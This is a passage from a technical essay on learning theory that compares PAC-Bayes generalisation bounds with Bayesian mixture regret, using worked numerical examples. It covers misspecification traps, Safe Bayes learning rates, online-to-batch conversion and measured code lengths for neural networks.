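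The mixture nevertheless beat the best single model in total log loss, by more than 30 nats at about 90 examples, because it predicted a very small variance near zero, where half the points lie. Grünwald and van Ommen call such an advantage hypercompression, and it would almost never happen if the model and prior were right. Under P_θ, the ratio M(xⁿ)/P_θ(xⁿ) has a mean of at most one, so by Markov's inequality the mixture beats the true hypothesis by K nats with probability at most exp(−K). An advantage of 30 nats is therefore strong evidence that the model or the prior is wrong.

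Enlarging the class to include every mixture of its members would restore convergence in log loss. But Grünwald and Langford point out that this may not improve classification, because the mixture closest to the truth in KL divergence may have a higher error rate than the best single classifier.

### How bad the limit can be

Zhu, Ohannessian and Srebro (2026), in *Overfitting and Generalizing with (PAC) Bayesian Prediction in Noisy Binary Classification*, work out exactly how much error this kind of overfitting can cause. Their learning rule chooses the ρ that minimises

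n H(E_ρ[r(θ)]) + λ KL(ρ‖π),

where r(θ) is the error rate on the training data and ρ must have an average training error of at most one half. A larger λ keeps ρ closer to the prior. Dividing by λ shows that 1/λ weights the data much as η does in a Gibbs posterior.

At λ = 1 the rule is a form of Bayesian inference. It gives the posterior that results from estimating one noise rate by maximum marginal likelihood and then applying Bayes' rule with that rate. As n grows, the highest error rate to which this rule can converge is

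1 − exp(−H(L*)),

or 1 − 2^(−H(L*)) with entropy in bits. Here L* is the error rate of some competing distribution whose divergence from the prior stays bounded. If 10% is achievable, the limit can be about 28%.

The formula can be explained by a variant of the trap in which each bad classifier errs independently with probability q on every example. Each one fits all n examples perfectly with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, so the first one to do so has a prior penalty of about −n ln(1 − q). This penalty is less than the good classifier's total log loss, nH(L*), when q is below 1 − exp(−H(L*)).

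The 28% is the error rate of a classifier drawn from ρ. In this variant, a vote among many bad classifiers would almost always be right, because their errors are independent. Grünwald and Langford's 23% is lower but also applies to votes.

For λ below 1, the limit is 1 − exp(−H(L*)/λ). For λ above 1, it is the q below one half that solves

−(λ − 1) ln[q^a + (1 − q)^a] = H(L*), with a = λ/(λ − 1).

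| λ | Worst limit if 1% is achievable | Worst limit if 10% is achievable |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 42.9% | 96.1% |
| 0.5 | 10.6% | 47.8% |
| 1 | 5.4% | 27.8% |
| 2 | 2.8% | 16.6% |
| 5 | 1.6% | 12.2% |
| 10 | 1.3% | 11.0% |

Raising λ from 1 to 2 would stop the trap from working with 20% classifiers, since the limit is then at most 16.6%, but a trap with 15% classifiers would still work. For any fixed λ, someone can build a problem with bad classifiers just good enough for the trap to work, so λ has to grow with n.

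Zhu and colleagues show that the limiting error depends on how λ scales with n. If λ shrinks to zero, overfitting can be catastrophic, with a limiting error as high as 100%. If λ is fixed at 1 or more, overfitting is "tempered", meaning the error is worse than L* but better than chance. If λ grows without limit but more slowly than n/ln n, the error converges to L* or better. If λ grows faster than n, the rule barely learns from the data, and its error can approach one half.

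Their bound on the excess error has one term proportional to 1/λ and another proportional to λ(KL(ρ*‖π) + ln n)/n, where ρ* is the competitor. The two balance at

λ = √(n/(KL(ρ*‖π) + ln n)),

which grows like √n apart from the logarithm. With 10,000 examples and a divergence of 10 nats, λ is about 23. Zhu and Srebro (2025), in *Quantifying Overfitting along the Regularization Path for Two-Part-Code MDL in Supervised Classification*, had already proved the same limits for rules that pick one classifier from a countable list. The 2026 results extend them to continuous priors and randomised predictors.

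The rule estimates a single noise rate, whereas the full Bayes posterior averages over all noise rates. Zhu and colleagues prove that the full posterior can do just as badly, because for any value below the limit there is a problem on which its error converges to that value. They do not prove matching upper bounds for the full posterior, so 28% is not known to be its worst case. They also do not show that a growing λ makes it consistent.

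Zhu and colleagues show that any fixed prior on the noise rate that satisfies their conditions gives the same behaviour as λ = 1 in the long run, so choosing a better one does not avoid the trap. To reproduce a λ above 1, the prior has to favour noise rates near one half more strongly as n grows. Such a prior gives less weight to a perfect fit, but it no longer describes what anyone believed before choosing a sample size.

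### Why PAC-Bayes leads to a smaller learning rate

The exponent η on the likelihood is often called the learning rate. Ordinary Bayes can safely use η = 1 when the model is right because the likelihood ratio P_θ(x)/P_θ0(x) then has a mean of at most one under the true model. A wrong hypothesis therefore has probability at most 1/K of looking K times as likely as the true one, and the prior limits the combined effect of all such hypotheses. If the model is wrong, the ratio against the best hypothesis can have a mean above one. In the first trap, the mean is about 1.6 for a bad classifier with a noise rate near zero.

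PAC-Bayes makes no such assumption about the likelihood, and the term ηC²/8 in the linear bound shrinks only if η does. Minimising the bound over η gives

η = √(8(KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ))/n) / C,

which falls like 1/√n if the divergence stays bounded.

This is close to the choice Zhu and colleagues recommend. At a training error of 10%, their rule gives a Gibbs posterior for 0–1 loss with η = 2.2/λ, so λ = 23 corresponds to η = 0.096. For the same 10,000 examples and divergence of 10 nats, and with δ = 0.05, the linear bound is smallest at η = 0.102. The two values are this close partly by luck, because Zhu and colleagues leave the constants in their bound unspecified, but both shrink at about the same rate.

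Grünwald and Langford had already shown that minimising a simple bound of this type avoids the trap. They choose the classifier with the smallest value of

r(θ) + √((ln(1/π(θ)) + ln n)/(2n)).

With 1,000 examples, the bad classifier that fits the data perfectly scores 0 + 0.385, and the good one scores 0.100 + 0.062. The rule therefore selects the good classifier, although Bayes' rule with the same prior and data gives the bad one a log posterior more than 30 nats higher.

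### Finding the learning rate from data

A learning rate of order 1/√n protects against the worst case, but it wastes data when the model is right or nearly so. Grünwald, in *The Safe Bayesian*, defines a critical learning rate as the largest η, up to 1, for which

E[(P_θ(x)/P_θ̃(x))^η] ≤ 1 for every θ,

where θ̃ is the best hypothesis in the class and the average is over the true source. If the model is right, the critical rate is 1. In the first trap it is about 0.37. At or below the critical rate, the usual convergence proofs work again, but the rate depends on the unknown source.

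Safe Bayes is Grünwald's method for choosing η without knowing the source:

- List candidate values 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, down to about 1/√n.
- For each candidate, go through the data in order. At each step, compute the generalised posterior from the earlier examples and record its average log loss on the next one, which is the expected loss of a Gibbs predictor.
- Choose the η with the smallest total. Then average the posteriors from all the steps at that η.

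Each η must be scored by its Gibbs loss. The usual Bayesian approach would use the mixture's log loss, but a mixture of bad hypotheses can have very low log loss, so this approach tends to choose η too large. A Gibbs predictor's expected loss cannot be lower than that of the best hypothesis, so a low Gibbs loss means that most of the posterior is on hypotheses that are good individually. The total Gibbs loss minus the total mixture loss is the Jensen gap summed over the sequence. Grünwald calls this the mixability gap, and it stays small if the posterior concentrates.

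Grünwald proves that, up to constant factors and a ln ln n term, Safe Bayes does as well as a learner that knew the critical rate and used a quarter of it. The proof requires a bound on the ratio between the probabilities that any two hypotheses assign to the same outcome. That condition rules out the Gaussian regression models that Grünwald and van Ommen tested. The result also depends on the order of the data, and it is unclear whether the final averaging is necessary.

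Safe Bayes still worked well in the experiments. In the polynomial example with 100 points, it chose an η of about 0.4 and removed most of the overfitting. Choosing η by maximum marginal likelihood failed badly, and standard model selection methods, including several forms of cross-validation, also had severe problems on these data. When the model was right, Safe Bayes was hardly worse than ordinary Bayes and sometimes better. But the data were simulated to show what can go wrong, and Grünwald and van Ommen say that further study is needed to learn how often such problems occur in real data.

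A 2023 comparison by Wu and Martin, cited in *Learning rate selection via weighted Fisher divergence* (2026), found that no method for choosing η dealt with severe misspecification in every case. *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian inference* (2025) reports that if η stays bounded, the forecast from the generalised posterior converges to that of the single maximum-likelihood estimate as n grows. A bounded η therefore affects the forecasts at moderate sample sizes but not their limit.

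Someone who cares only about log loss should keep η = 1 and use the mixture. Grünwald gives three reasons to do otherwise. The predictions may be impossible to average, as with pure labels. The loss of interest may not be log loss. Or the aim may be to find a single understandable model. In biology, for example, a mixture of wrong evolutionary trees is of little use even if it predicts DNA sequences well.

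### What PAC-Bayes misses

Standard PAC-Bayes bounds have the opposite weakness. They bound the Gibbs predictor's risk, so they don't reflect any gain from averaging. In classification, they also imply a bound on the risk of the weighted vote, because the vote is wrong only when classifiers holding at least half of ρ's weight are wrong. But this bound is twice as large as the Gibbs bound, even though the vote may be far more accurate. For example, a vote among many classifiers with independent 28% errors is almost always right, but this argument guarantees only that its error rate is at most 56%.

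Under log loss, minimising the Gibbs loss can also lead to the wrong ρ. Morningstar and colleagues give an example in which the model is a Gaussian with variance 1 and an unknown mean, but the data come from two wider Gaussians whose centres are far apart. The usual objective gives the Bayes posterior, and with five data points the KL divergence of its forecast from the truth was 6.7 nats. With infinitely many points it would be 6.9 nats, because the posterior would put all its weight on one mean between the two groups. A ρ spread over many means could match the truth almost exactly.

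Their remedy is to draw m hypotheses θ1, …, θm independently from ρ, average the probabilities they give to the outcome, and take the log loss of that average. The expected loss,

E[−ln((1/m) Σ P_θj(x))],

equals the Gibbs loss at m = 1 and falls towards the mixture's loss as m grows. For the three coins after ten tosses, two draws give 0.553, about halfway between the Gibbs loss of 0.573 and the mixture's 0.532.

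The PAC-Bayes proof then works as before, with groups of m hypotheses in place of single ones. The divergence between two such groups is m times KL(ρ‖π), and the proof divides it by ηmn, so with probability at least 1 − δ,

mixture's risk ≤ (average m-draw loss on the data) + KL(ρ‖π)/(ηn) + ln(1/δ)/(ηmn) + ψ.

The last term, ψ, accounts for the gap between training and new data for hypotheses drawn from the prior. It does not depend on ρ, so a user can ignore it when choosing ρ. In the Gaussian example, minimising the other terms reduced the divergence from 6.7 to 0.26 nats. The change takes one line of code, which replaces an average of logarithms with the logarithm of an average.

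The method improves predictions more reliably than it tightens guarantees. If the log loss lies between 0 and C, Hoeffding's inequality limits ψ to ηmC²/8, which grows with the number of draws m. Keeping this limit fixed when going from one draw to ten requires dividing η by ten, which makes the divergence term ten times as large. The bound is lower only if averaging reduces the loss by more than this increase.

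*Predictively Oriented Posteriors* (2025) pursues the same goal with a posterior that, as data accumulate, settles on the average of hypotheses that predicts best, whereas Bayes and Gibbs posteriors usually settle on one hypothesis. *Duality and Error for Predictively Oriented Inference* (2026) gives a small example in which the best mixture predicts strictly better than every single model, yet no mixture reproduces the true distribution. It also notes that an existing convergence guarantee assumes that some best mixture has finite KL divergence from the prior. This assumption fails if the prior is continuous and the only best mixture puts all its weight on a few separate points.

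## When each guarantee is tighter

Suppose a forecaster has to predict yes-or-no labels from inputs, and one of its hypotheses has a prior probability of 2^(−20), about one in a million. Over n = 10,000 examples, a mixture's total regret against that hypothesis is at most 20 ln 2, or 13.9 nats, which is 0.0014 per label. A PAC-Bayes learner that selects the same hypothesis pays the same 13.9 nats, because KL(ρ‖π) is ln(1/π) when ρ is a single point. With δ = 0.05, the right-hand side of the Seeger–Maurer bound is

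(13.86 + ln(1/0.05) + ln(2√10,000)) / 10,000 = (13.86 + 3.00 + 5.30) / 10,000 = 0.0022.

The hypothesis's true error rate is at most 0.0022 if it made no training errors, and at most 0.121 if it was wrong on 10% of the training examples.

These numbers are not yet comparable, because they measure different things:

| | Mixture regret: 0.0014 | Seeger–Maurer: 0.0022 or 0.121 |
|---|---|---|
| What it limits | Excess loss relative to the hypothesis | Total error rate |
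| Loss | Log loss | 0–1 loss |
| Where it applies | Average over 10,000 successive forecasts | One fresh example |
| How surely it holds | On every sequence | For at least 95% of training sets |

### From a sequence to a fresh example

Each forecast uses only earlier examples, so if the examples are independent draws from one source, the forecaster's expected loss on the next example equals its current risk. Averaged over all 10,000 steps, the expected risk therefore exceeds that of the hypothesis by at most 0.0014 nats. A learner can stop at a random step and keep its current forecaster, or average all 10,000 forecasts. Averaging is at least as good because log loss is convex. *Online-to-PAC Conversions* (Lugosi and Neu, 2023) describes this classical online-to-batch conversion for general losses.

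The conversion needs independent data, which the regret bound does not. It also avoids the weak point in Feder and colleagues' batch argument, but it includes early forecasts made with little data. In the earlier example with 50 effective parameters, the average regret was about nine times the last forecast's share. Averaging only the later forecasts can reduce this gap. Van der Hoeven, Zhivotovskiy and Cesa-Bianchi (2023), in *High-Probability Risk Bounds via Sequential Predictors*, use that method to estimate a distribution over d outcomes with an error of order d/n, while conventional online algorithms can do no better than (d ln n)/n.

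For logistic regression, the conversion can give a better risk bound than direct analysis. *Refined Risk Bounds for Unbounded Losses via Transductive Priors* (2024) obtains a risk bound that holds for any distribution of the inputs and does not grow with the length of the best weight vector, unlike the bound of Kakade and Ng.

### From log loss to mistakes

Pinsker's inequality bounds the total variation distance between two distributions by √(KL/2), so a small KL divergence implies a small error in the forecast probabilities. If the hypothesis with prior mass 2^(−20) is the true model, the mixture's expected KL divergence from it averages at most 0.0014 per label, and the average total variation distance is at most about 0.026.

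A forecaster who always predicts the more probable label makes extra errors at a rate of at most twice this distance, or 0.053. This is larger than the 0.021 gap between the PAC-Bayes bound and a training error of 10%. But Pinsker's inequality allows for labels that are nearly coin tosses, where a tiny error in the forecast can change the predicted label. If the labels are more predictable than that, most of the 0.053 disappears.

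Suppose first that the labels contain no noise and each hypothesis is certain of its labels. The mixture incurs a loss of at least ln 2 on each mistake and at most 20 ln 2 in total, so it makes at most 20 mistakes in 10,000 predictions, a rate of 0.0020. The PAC-Bayes bound of 0.0022 is almost the same, although it applies to new examples with 95% confidence. A direct calculation would tighten it to 0.0017. A hypothesis with error rate p fits n independent examples with probability at most exp(−pn), and setting this equal to δπ gives p = (13.86 + 3.00)/10,000.

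If noise flips each label with probability 0.1 and the hypotheses allow for this, the mixture can predict the less likely label only when it gives the likelier one a probability of at most one half instead of 0.9. Its divergence from the true distribution at that step is then at least ln 2 − H(0.1) = 0.368 nats. The expected sum of the divergences is at most 13.86 nats, so the expected number of such predictions is at most 38. Each raises the chance of an error from 0.1 to 0.9, which adds at most about 30 expected errors in 10,000 predictions, a rate of 0.003.

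The mixture's expected error rate is therefore at most 0.103, compared with the PAC-Bayes bound of 0.121. The 0.103 figure depends on the noise model being right. If the noise model is wrong, a mixture can have low log loss and still make many mistakes, as Grünwald and Langford's example showed.

### From an average to a confidence level

The mixture's 0.103 is an average over data sets, and a particular data set could be worse. If the true model is in the class, the excess log loss is a KL divergence and cannot be negative, so Markov's inequality turns its average of 0.0014 into a limit of 0.0014/0.05 = 0.028 nats with 95% confidence. This limit is proportional to 1/δ, so at δ = 0.001 it rises to 1.4 nats, twice the total loss from guessing fifty-fifty. A PAC-Bayes bound depends on ln(1/δ) instead, so the same change adds only 3.9 nats to a numerator that already exceeds 20.

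The textbook *Online Learning* (2019) gives a conversion with a logarithmic dependence on δ. It uses Azuma's inequality, a version of Hoeffding's for quantities that arrive in sequence. This adds a term of order √(ln(1/δ)/n), which is about 0.027 here if the losses lie between 0 and 1. The added term is twenty times the average regret and shrinks more slowly as n grows.

Audibert proved in *No fast exponential deviation inequalities for the progressive mixture rule* that a better proof cannot always remove this term. The progressive mixture averages the successive Bayesian forecasts, using a suitable learning rate. Its expected excess risk over the best of M predictors is of order (ln M)/n for squared loss and some other curved losses. Yet for every large n, there are a learning problem and a value of ε for which the excess risk is at least of order √(ln(1/ε)/n) with probability ε.

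Two predictors are enough to show this. Suppose the outcome is 1 with probability 0.505 and −1 otherwise. One predictor always forecasts 1 and has a squared-error risk of 1.98. The other always forecasts −1 and has a risk of 2.02. A forecast of 0, halfway between them, has a risk of 1.00.

At each step, the posterior depends only on how many more 1s than −1s have appeared. In most samples, this count is positive at some steps and negative at others, so the average of the forecasts lies between 1 and −1 and has much lower risk than either predictor. Occasionally, the first outcomes are all −1 and the count stays below zero. Almost every posterior then puts more weight on the wrong predictor, and the average has an excess risk of nearly 0.04. Audibert's bound on the expected excess is 0.0006 for 10,000 examples, and it still holds because the large gains on ordinary samples offset the losses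 on these rare ones.

In Audibert's construction, the probability of these unlucky runs falls like a power of n. At that probability, a fast bound with a logarithmic dependence on δ would allow an excess of only order (ln n)/n, but the actual excess is of order √((ln n)/n). The problem cannot arise in this form for log loss when the true model is in the class, because no forecast beats the truth on average, so no run has a negative excess to offset the large excess of the unlucky ones.

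Changing the algorithm solves the problem. Van der Hoeven and colleagues compare each hypothesis with the learner through a shifted loss, which scores the midpoint between the hypothesis's forecast and the learner's own. For a curved loss, the midpoint does better than the average of the two losses by an amount that grows with the square of their difference. This gain cancels the random variation that caused the 1/√n term. If the learner runs exponential weights on the shifted loss and averages its forecasts, its excess risk is at most

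[2 ln(1/π) + 8 max(m, 1) ln(1/δ)] / n

for log loss, with probability at least 1 − δ. Here m limits the difference between the losses of any hypothesis and the learner. If all forecast probabilities stay between 0.05 and 0.95, m is 2.94 and the limit in the running example is 0.0098. That is seven times the average regret but about a third of the limit from Markov's inequality, and it does not require a true model in the class.

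Earlier results covered learners whose predictor stays inside a convex class. For these learners, *Fast rates with high probability in exp-concave statistical learning* (2016) shows that logarithmic regret gives a fast bound with high probability, though with an extra factor of ln n. A mixture usually lies outside its class, so its confidence bounds are easy to get wrong. Van der Hoeven and colleagues report that an earlier conversion for logistic regression relied on a standard method for boosting confidence, but other researchers later found that the method fails for predictors outside the class.

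### From regret to a PAC-Bayes bound

Huggins and Tenenbaum prove in *Risk and Regret of Hierarchical Bayesian Learners* that an upper bound on a Bayesian mixture's regret can also replace the divergence in a PAC-Bayes bound. This works because KL(π(·|S)‖π) is only part of the mixture's regret against the best-fitting hypothesis, as in the example of 100 coin tosses, so the divergence is never larger than an upper bound on that regret.

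In their version, with probability at least 1 − δ, the Gibbs predictor's risk and empirical risk differ by at most

√[κ (regret bound + ln(κ′/δ)) / n], with κ > ½ and κ′ = 2κ/(2κ − 1).

The posterior comes from log loss, but the risk can use any loss between 0 and 1. The data must be independent, but the model doesn't have to be correct. For a regret bound of 13.86 and the best κ, the margin is 0.032. Putting 13.86 into the Seeger–Maurer bound gives 0.0022 for the divergence between the two error rates.

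The method is most useful when nobody can compute the posterior exactly. In the earlier example of logistic regression with ten features and 10,000 examples, the regret was at most 32.6 nats. A single draw from the posterior therefore has an error rate within about 0.045 of its expected training error. Huggins and Tenenbaum also let any weight vector whose loss is below the posterior average replace the best-fitting one. This can tighten the bound under a prior that favours vectors with many zeros, because the best-fitting vector rarely has any.

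Lugosi and Neu derive PAC-Bayes bounds from the regret of an imaginary player, who never has to make a real prediction, rather than from the regret of the actual Bayesian learner. In each round of their "generalization game", the player chooses a distribution over hypotheses before seeing example t. Each hypothesis has a cost equal to its loss on the example minus its risk. Every hypothesis has an expected cost of zero, so the player's expected cost is also zero, whatever distribution they choose.

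Now compare the player with someone who used ρ, the learned distribution, in every round. That person's total cost is n times the average empirical risk minus n times the average risk. It is very negative if ρ overfits. The definition of regret gives

E_ρ[R(θ)] − E_ρ[r(θ)] = (player's regret against ρ)/n − (player's average cost).

The average cost has mean zero and stays close to it with high probability. If some strategy has a small regret against every ρ, then no ρ can overfit by much. Exponential weights with prior π and losses between 0 and 1 has a regret of at most KL(ρ‖π)/η + ηn/8, and this recovers the usual linear bound up to the confidence term. Other online algorithms give other bounds. One that needs no learning rate yields

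√[(3KL(ρ‖π) + 9)/n] + √[ln(1/δ)/(2n)],

which has no logarithm of n.

Removing the logarithm helps little in practice. In the running example this margin is 0.083, compared with 0.021 for Seeger–Maurer at a training error of 10%. Even if ρ = π, the new bound would beat the square-root form of Maurer's only with more than 10²⁷ examples. Lugosi and Neu present these results mainly to show what the method can do. They also derive a bound that shrinks like 1/n when the training loss is zero. In the running example it gives 0.0067, three times the Seeger–Maurer figure at zero training loss.

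### How noise sets the rate

The Seeger–Maurer margin in the running example is 0.0022 with no training errors and 0.021 with a 10% training error rate. With ten times as many examples, the margin without errors would shrink almost tenfold, and the margin at 10% by a factor of about three. Part of this slower rate is unavoidable for any limit on the total error. A hypothesis with a true error rate of 10% makes about 1,000 mistakes in 10,000 examples, with a standard deviation of 30. Even for one hypothesis fixed in advance, a 95% limit has to allow about 0.005 for this random variation.

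Excess risk can shrink faster because it compares two hypotheses on the same noisy labels. On inputs where their predictions agree, the noise affects both equally and cancels. Only inputs where they disagree affect the comparison, and a hypothesis close to the best one rarely disagrees with it.

The Bernstein condition makes this precise. Let X_θ be the loss of θ minus the loss of the best hypothesis on a fresh example. The condition holds with exponent β between 0 and 1 if, for some constant B,

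E[X_θ²] ≤ B (E[X_θ])^β for every θ.

If the best classifier errs only because 10% of the labels are randomly flipped, then for any other classifier, E[X_θ²] is the probability that it disagrees with the best one, and E[X_θ] is 0.8 times that probability. The condition then holds with β = 1 and B = 1.25. If classifiers disagree mostly on inputs whose labels are almost equally likely to be either class, E[X_θ] can be tiny while E[X_θ²] is not, and β may be zero.

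Grünwald and Mehta (2017), in *A Tight Excess Risk Bound via a Unified PAC-Bayesian–Rademacher–Shtarkov–MDL Complexity*, use this condition to bound the excess risk of a PAC-Bayes posterior. If ρ fits the training data at least as well as the best hypothesis does, the excess is of order (KL(ρ‖π)/n)^(1/(2−β)). Ignoring constants, the running example gives:

| β | Rate | Value for 13.86 nats and n = 10,000 |
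|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/√n | 0.037 |
| 1/2 | 1/n^(2/3) | 0.012 |
| 1 | 1/n | 0.0014 |

With favourable noise, PAC-Bayes and mixture regret therefore have the same rate, but PAC-Bayes has worse constants. In one case that Grünwald and Mehta work out, the best available guarantee in expectation is six times the divergence divided by n, or 0.0083.

Log loss needs no separate noise condition when the true model is in the class, because Grünwald's critical learning rate is then 1 no matter how noisy the outcomes are. A mixture's excess log loss can therefore fall as 1/n even on coin tosses. The error in its forecast probabilities still falls only as 1/√n, because an error of ε in a probability adds about ε² to the excess log loss.

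Grünwald and Mehta's bound also explains why the two theories share so much. They turn each hypothesis into a probability density by multiplying the true density by exp(−ηX_θ) and rescaling. Under log loss with η = 1 and a correct model, this gives back P_θ. They then define a complexity that depends on a freely chosen "luckiness function". With a constant function and a learner that picks the best-fitting hypothesis, the complexity is the worst-case log-loss regret of Shtarkov's forecaster for the new densities, divided by η. If the function is π/ρ, the complexity is at most KL(ρ‖π)/η.

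Their main theorem bounds a version of the excess risk by the excess training loss plus this complexity, both per example. One exponential inequality gives the result in expectation and with high probability, so here a user doesn't have to choose between the two. The bounded version of the excess risk is

−(1/η) ln E[exp(−ηX_θ)],

which is never more than E[X_θ] and can be much less. The Bernstein condition limits the difference, and that step determines the rate. The full argument needs bounded losses, so it does not cover every mixture under log loss.

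Worst-case rates can also be misleading for a particular problem. For squared loss, no method that selects one of M predictors can guarantee an expected excess below order √((ln M)/n). *PAC-Bayesian aggregation and multi-armed bandits* (2010) therefore calls empirical risk minimisation a really poor method for this task, even with a penalty. But the worst-case problem changes with n, because the competing predictors must be close enough to be hard to tell apart with n samples.

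The result is different for a fixed problem. Suppose there are 2²⁰ classifiers and the best one's error rate is at least 0.1 below every other's. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that any other classifier has the lowest error on 10,000 examples is at most 2²⁰ exp(−50), or about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶, so the learner almost certainly has no excess risk. With a difference of 0.05, the same bound exceeds 1 and gives no guarantee.

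In *Reconciling Universal and Uniform Learning with Q-Aggregation*, Høgsgaard, Rebeschini and Wegel (2026) ask whether one algorithm can have both the best worst-case guarantee and this exponential rate on every fixed problem. For finite classes under squared loss, the progressive mixture has neither the best worst-case guarantee with high probability nor the exponential rate. Its average keeps the early forecasts, whose influence fades slowly. Q-aggregation has both. It chooses weights by balancing the training loss of the averaged prediction against the average training loss of the individual predictors. For countably infinite classes, Høgsgaard et al. prove that no algorithm can fully have both.

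### When the divergence is infinite for every prior

If a learner outputs an exact point in a continuous class, the standard PAC-Bayes bound can be infinite for every prior. Frey, Zhu and Gastpar (2026), in *Block-Sample MAC-Bayes Generalization Bounds*, give the example of a learner that estimates the mean of a Gaussian with variance 1 by the average of n observations. The loss is the squared distance from a new observation, capped at 1. This learner is simple and stable, but ρ puts all its probability on the average, which varies continuously with the data. Any fixed prior π gives probability zero to almost every possible average, so KL(ρ‖π) is almost surely infinite.

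Their bound divides the data into blocks of m observations. For each block, it uses the distribution of the output given that block alone, averaged over what the other blocks might contain. The average turns a single point into a Gaussian with variance (n − m)/n². If the prior has the same variance and is centred on the true mean, the expected divergence for one block is m/(2(n − m)). Adding up the n/m blocks and using a square-root bound gives

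expected generalisation gap ≤ ½ √(1/(2(n − m))).

With 10,000 observations and blocks of one, this is 0.0035. The standard bound corresponds to a single block, m = n, which makes the expression infinite. The finite bound is still far from exact. Without the cut-off on the loss, the expected gap would be 2/n, or 0.0002.

The bound requires some knowledge of the data distribution, because its divergences average over data that did not occur. It also limits only the average gap. Frey and colleagues construct a learner that usually has zero loss but occasionally overfits badly. Their bound on its average gap shrinks like 1/√n, but no bound that depends only logarithmically on 1/δ can shrink faster than about 1/ln n. Like Audibert's mixture, this learner has a good average but a bad tail.

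A Bayesian mixture predicts without choosing a single parameter value, so its regret stays finite in this problem. With a standard Gaussian prior on the mean and a true mean of 0.5, its expected regret is 4.2 nats over 10,000 observations, or 0.0004 per observation.

### Measured code lengths

Nobody can compute the exact mixture for neural networks, but there are two practical substitutes. A variational code chooses a simple ρ, usually a Gaussian with a separate mean and width for each weight. Its length is the average total log loss under ρ plus KL(ρ‖π), which is also the PAC-Bayes objective for log loss with η = 1. A sequential (or prequential) code trains a network on the labels seen so far, uses its forecasts to encode the next block of labels, and then retrains. Its length is the total log loss of those forecasts.

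In 2018 Léonard Blier and Yann Ollivier measured both for the labels of two image collections, in thousands of bits:

| Labels | Uniform guessing | Variational code | Sequential code |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 60,000 images | 199 | 22.2 | 4.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 images | 166 | 89.0 | 45.3 |

On MNIST, the variational code uses 0.26 nats per label and the sequential code uses 0.047. The variational code would be as short as the mixture's code only if ρ could be the exact posterior, and a Gaussian with independent weights approximates that posterior poorly. The measurements do not show how much of the gap comes from that poor approximation, because Blier and Ollivier chose the best network separately for each code, and the sequential code is not a mixture over a fixed prior.

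The comparison suggests that KL(ρ‖π) can greatly overstate what a network had to learn. The MNIST network of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, with its prior centered on the initial weights, had a divergence of about 8,300 nats, nearly three times the sequential code's total loss of about 2,800 nats on the same 60,000 labels. In 2022 Jörg Bornschein, Yazhe Li and Marcus Hutter found that training continuously while replaying earlier examples gives better results for the computation it uses than retraining block by block. They reported much shorter sequential codes for several image collections than earlier work had.

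A sequential run can also provide a certificate. Each network predicts the next labels before training uses them, so its mistakes are valid test errors. With 60,000 independent examples and 95% confidence, the average true error rate of the networks in the run, weighted by how many labels each one predicted, is at most 0.005 above the observed rate. The same bound holds for the expected error rate of a network drawn at random with those weights. It does not give the same guarantee for the last network, which is probably better and is the one most people would deploy.

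### Which guarantee to use

| Situation | Tighter guarantee | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A hypothesis fits noiseless labels perfectly | Almost equal | PAC-Bayes gives 0.0022 in the running example, and the mixture makes at most 20 mistakes in 10,000 |
| Noisy labels, true model in the class, interest in excess error | Mixture regret | With 10% noise, the average excess error is at most 0.003 |
| Noisy labels, interest in total error | PAC-Bayes | Regret is relative to a noise level that the user does not know |
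| Wrong model, 0–1 loss | PAC-Bayes | A mixture can have low log loss and many errors |
| Log loss with no upper limit | Mixture regret | Standard PAC-Bayes bounds need bounded losses or light tails |
| Dependent data, or data chosen by an opponent | Mixture regret | The basic bound holds on every sequence |
| Very high confidence from one training set | PAC-Bayes | The cost grows with ln(1/δ), whereas a mixture may have a bad tail |
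| A learner that outputs an exact point in a continuous class | Block-sample bound for the average gap; mixture regret if averaging is possible | KL(ρ‖π) is infinite |
| A large network, total log loss on data in hand | Sequential code | It avoids the cost of a crude approximation to the posterior |
| A large network, error rate of a predictor trained on all the data | PAC-Bayes with a trained prior | The divergence can be small, and the bound covers fresh examples |
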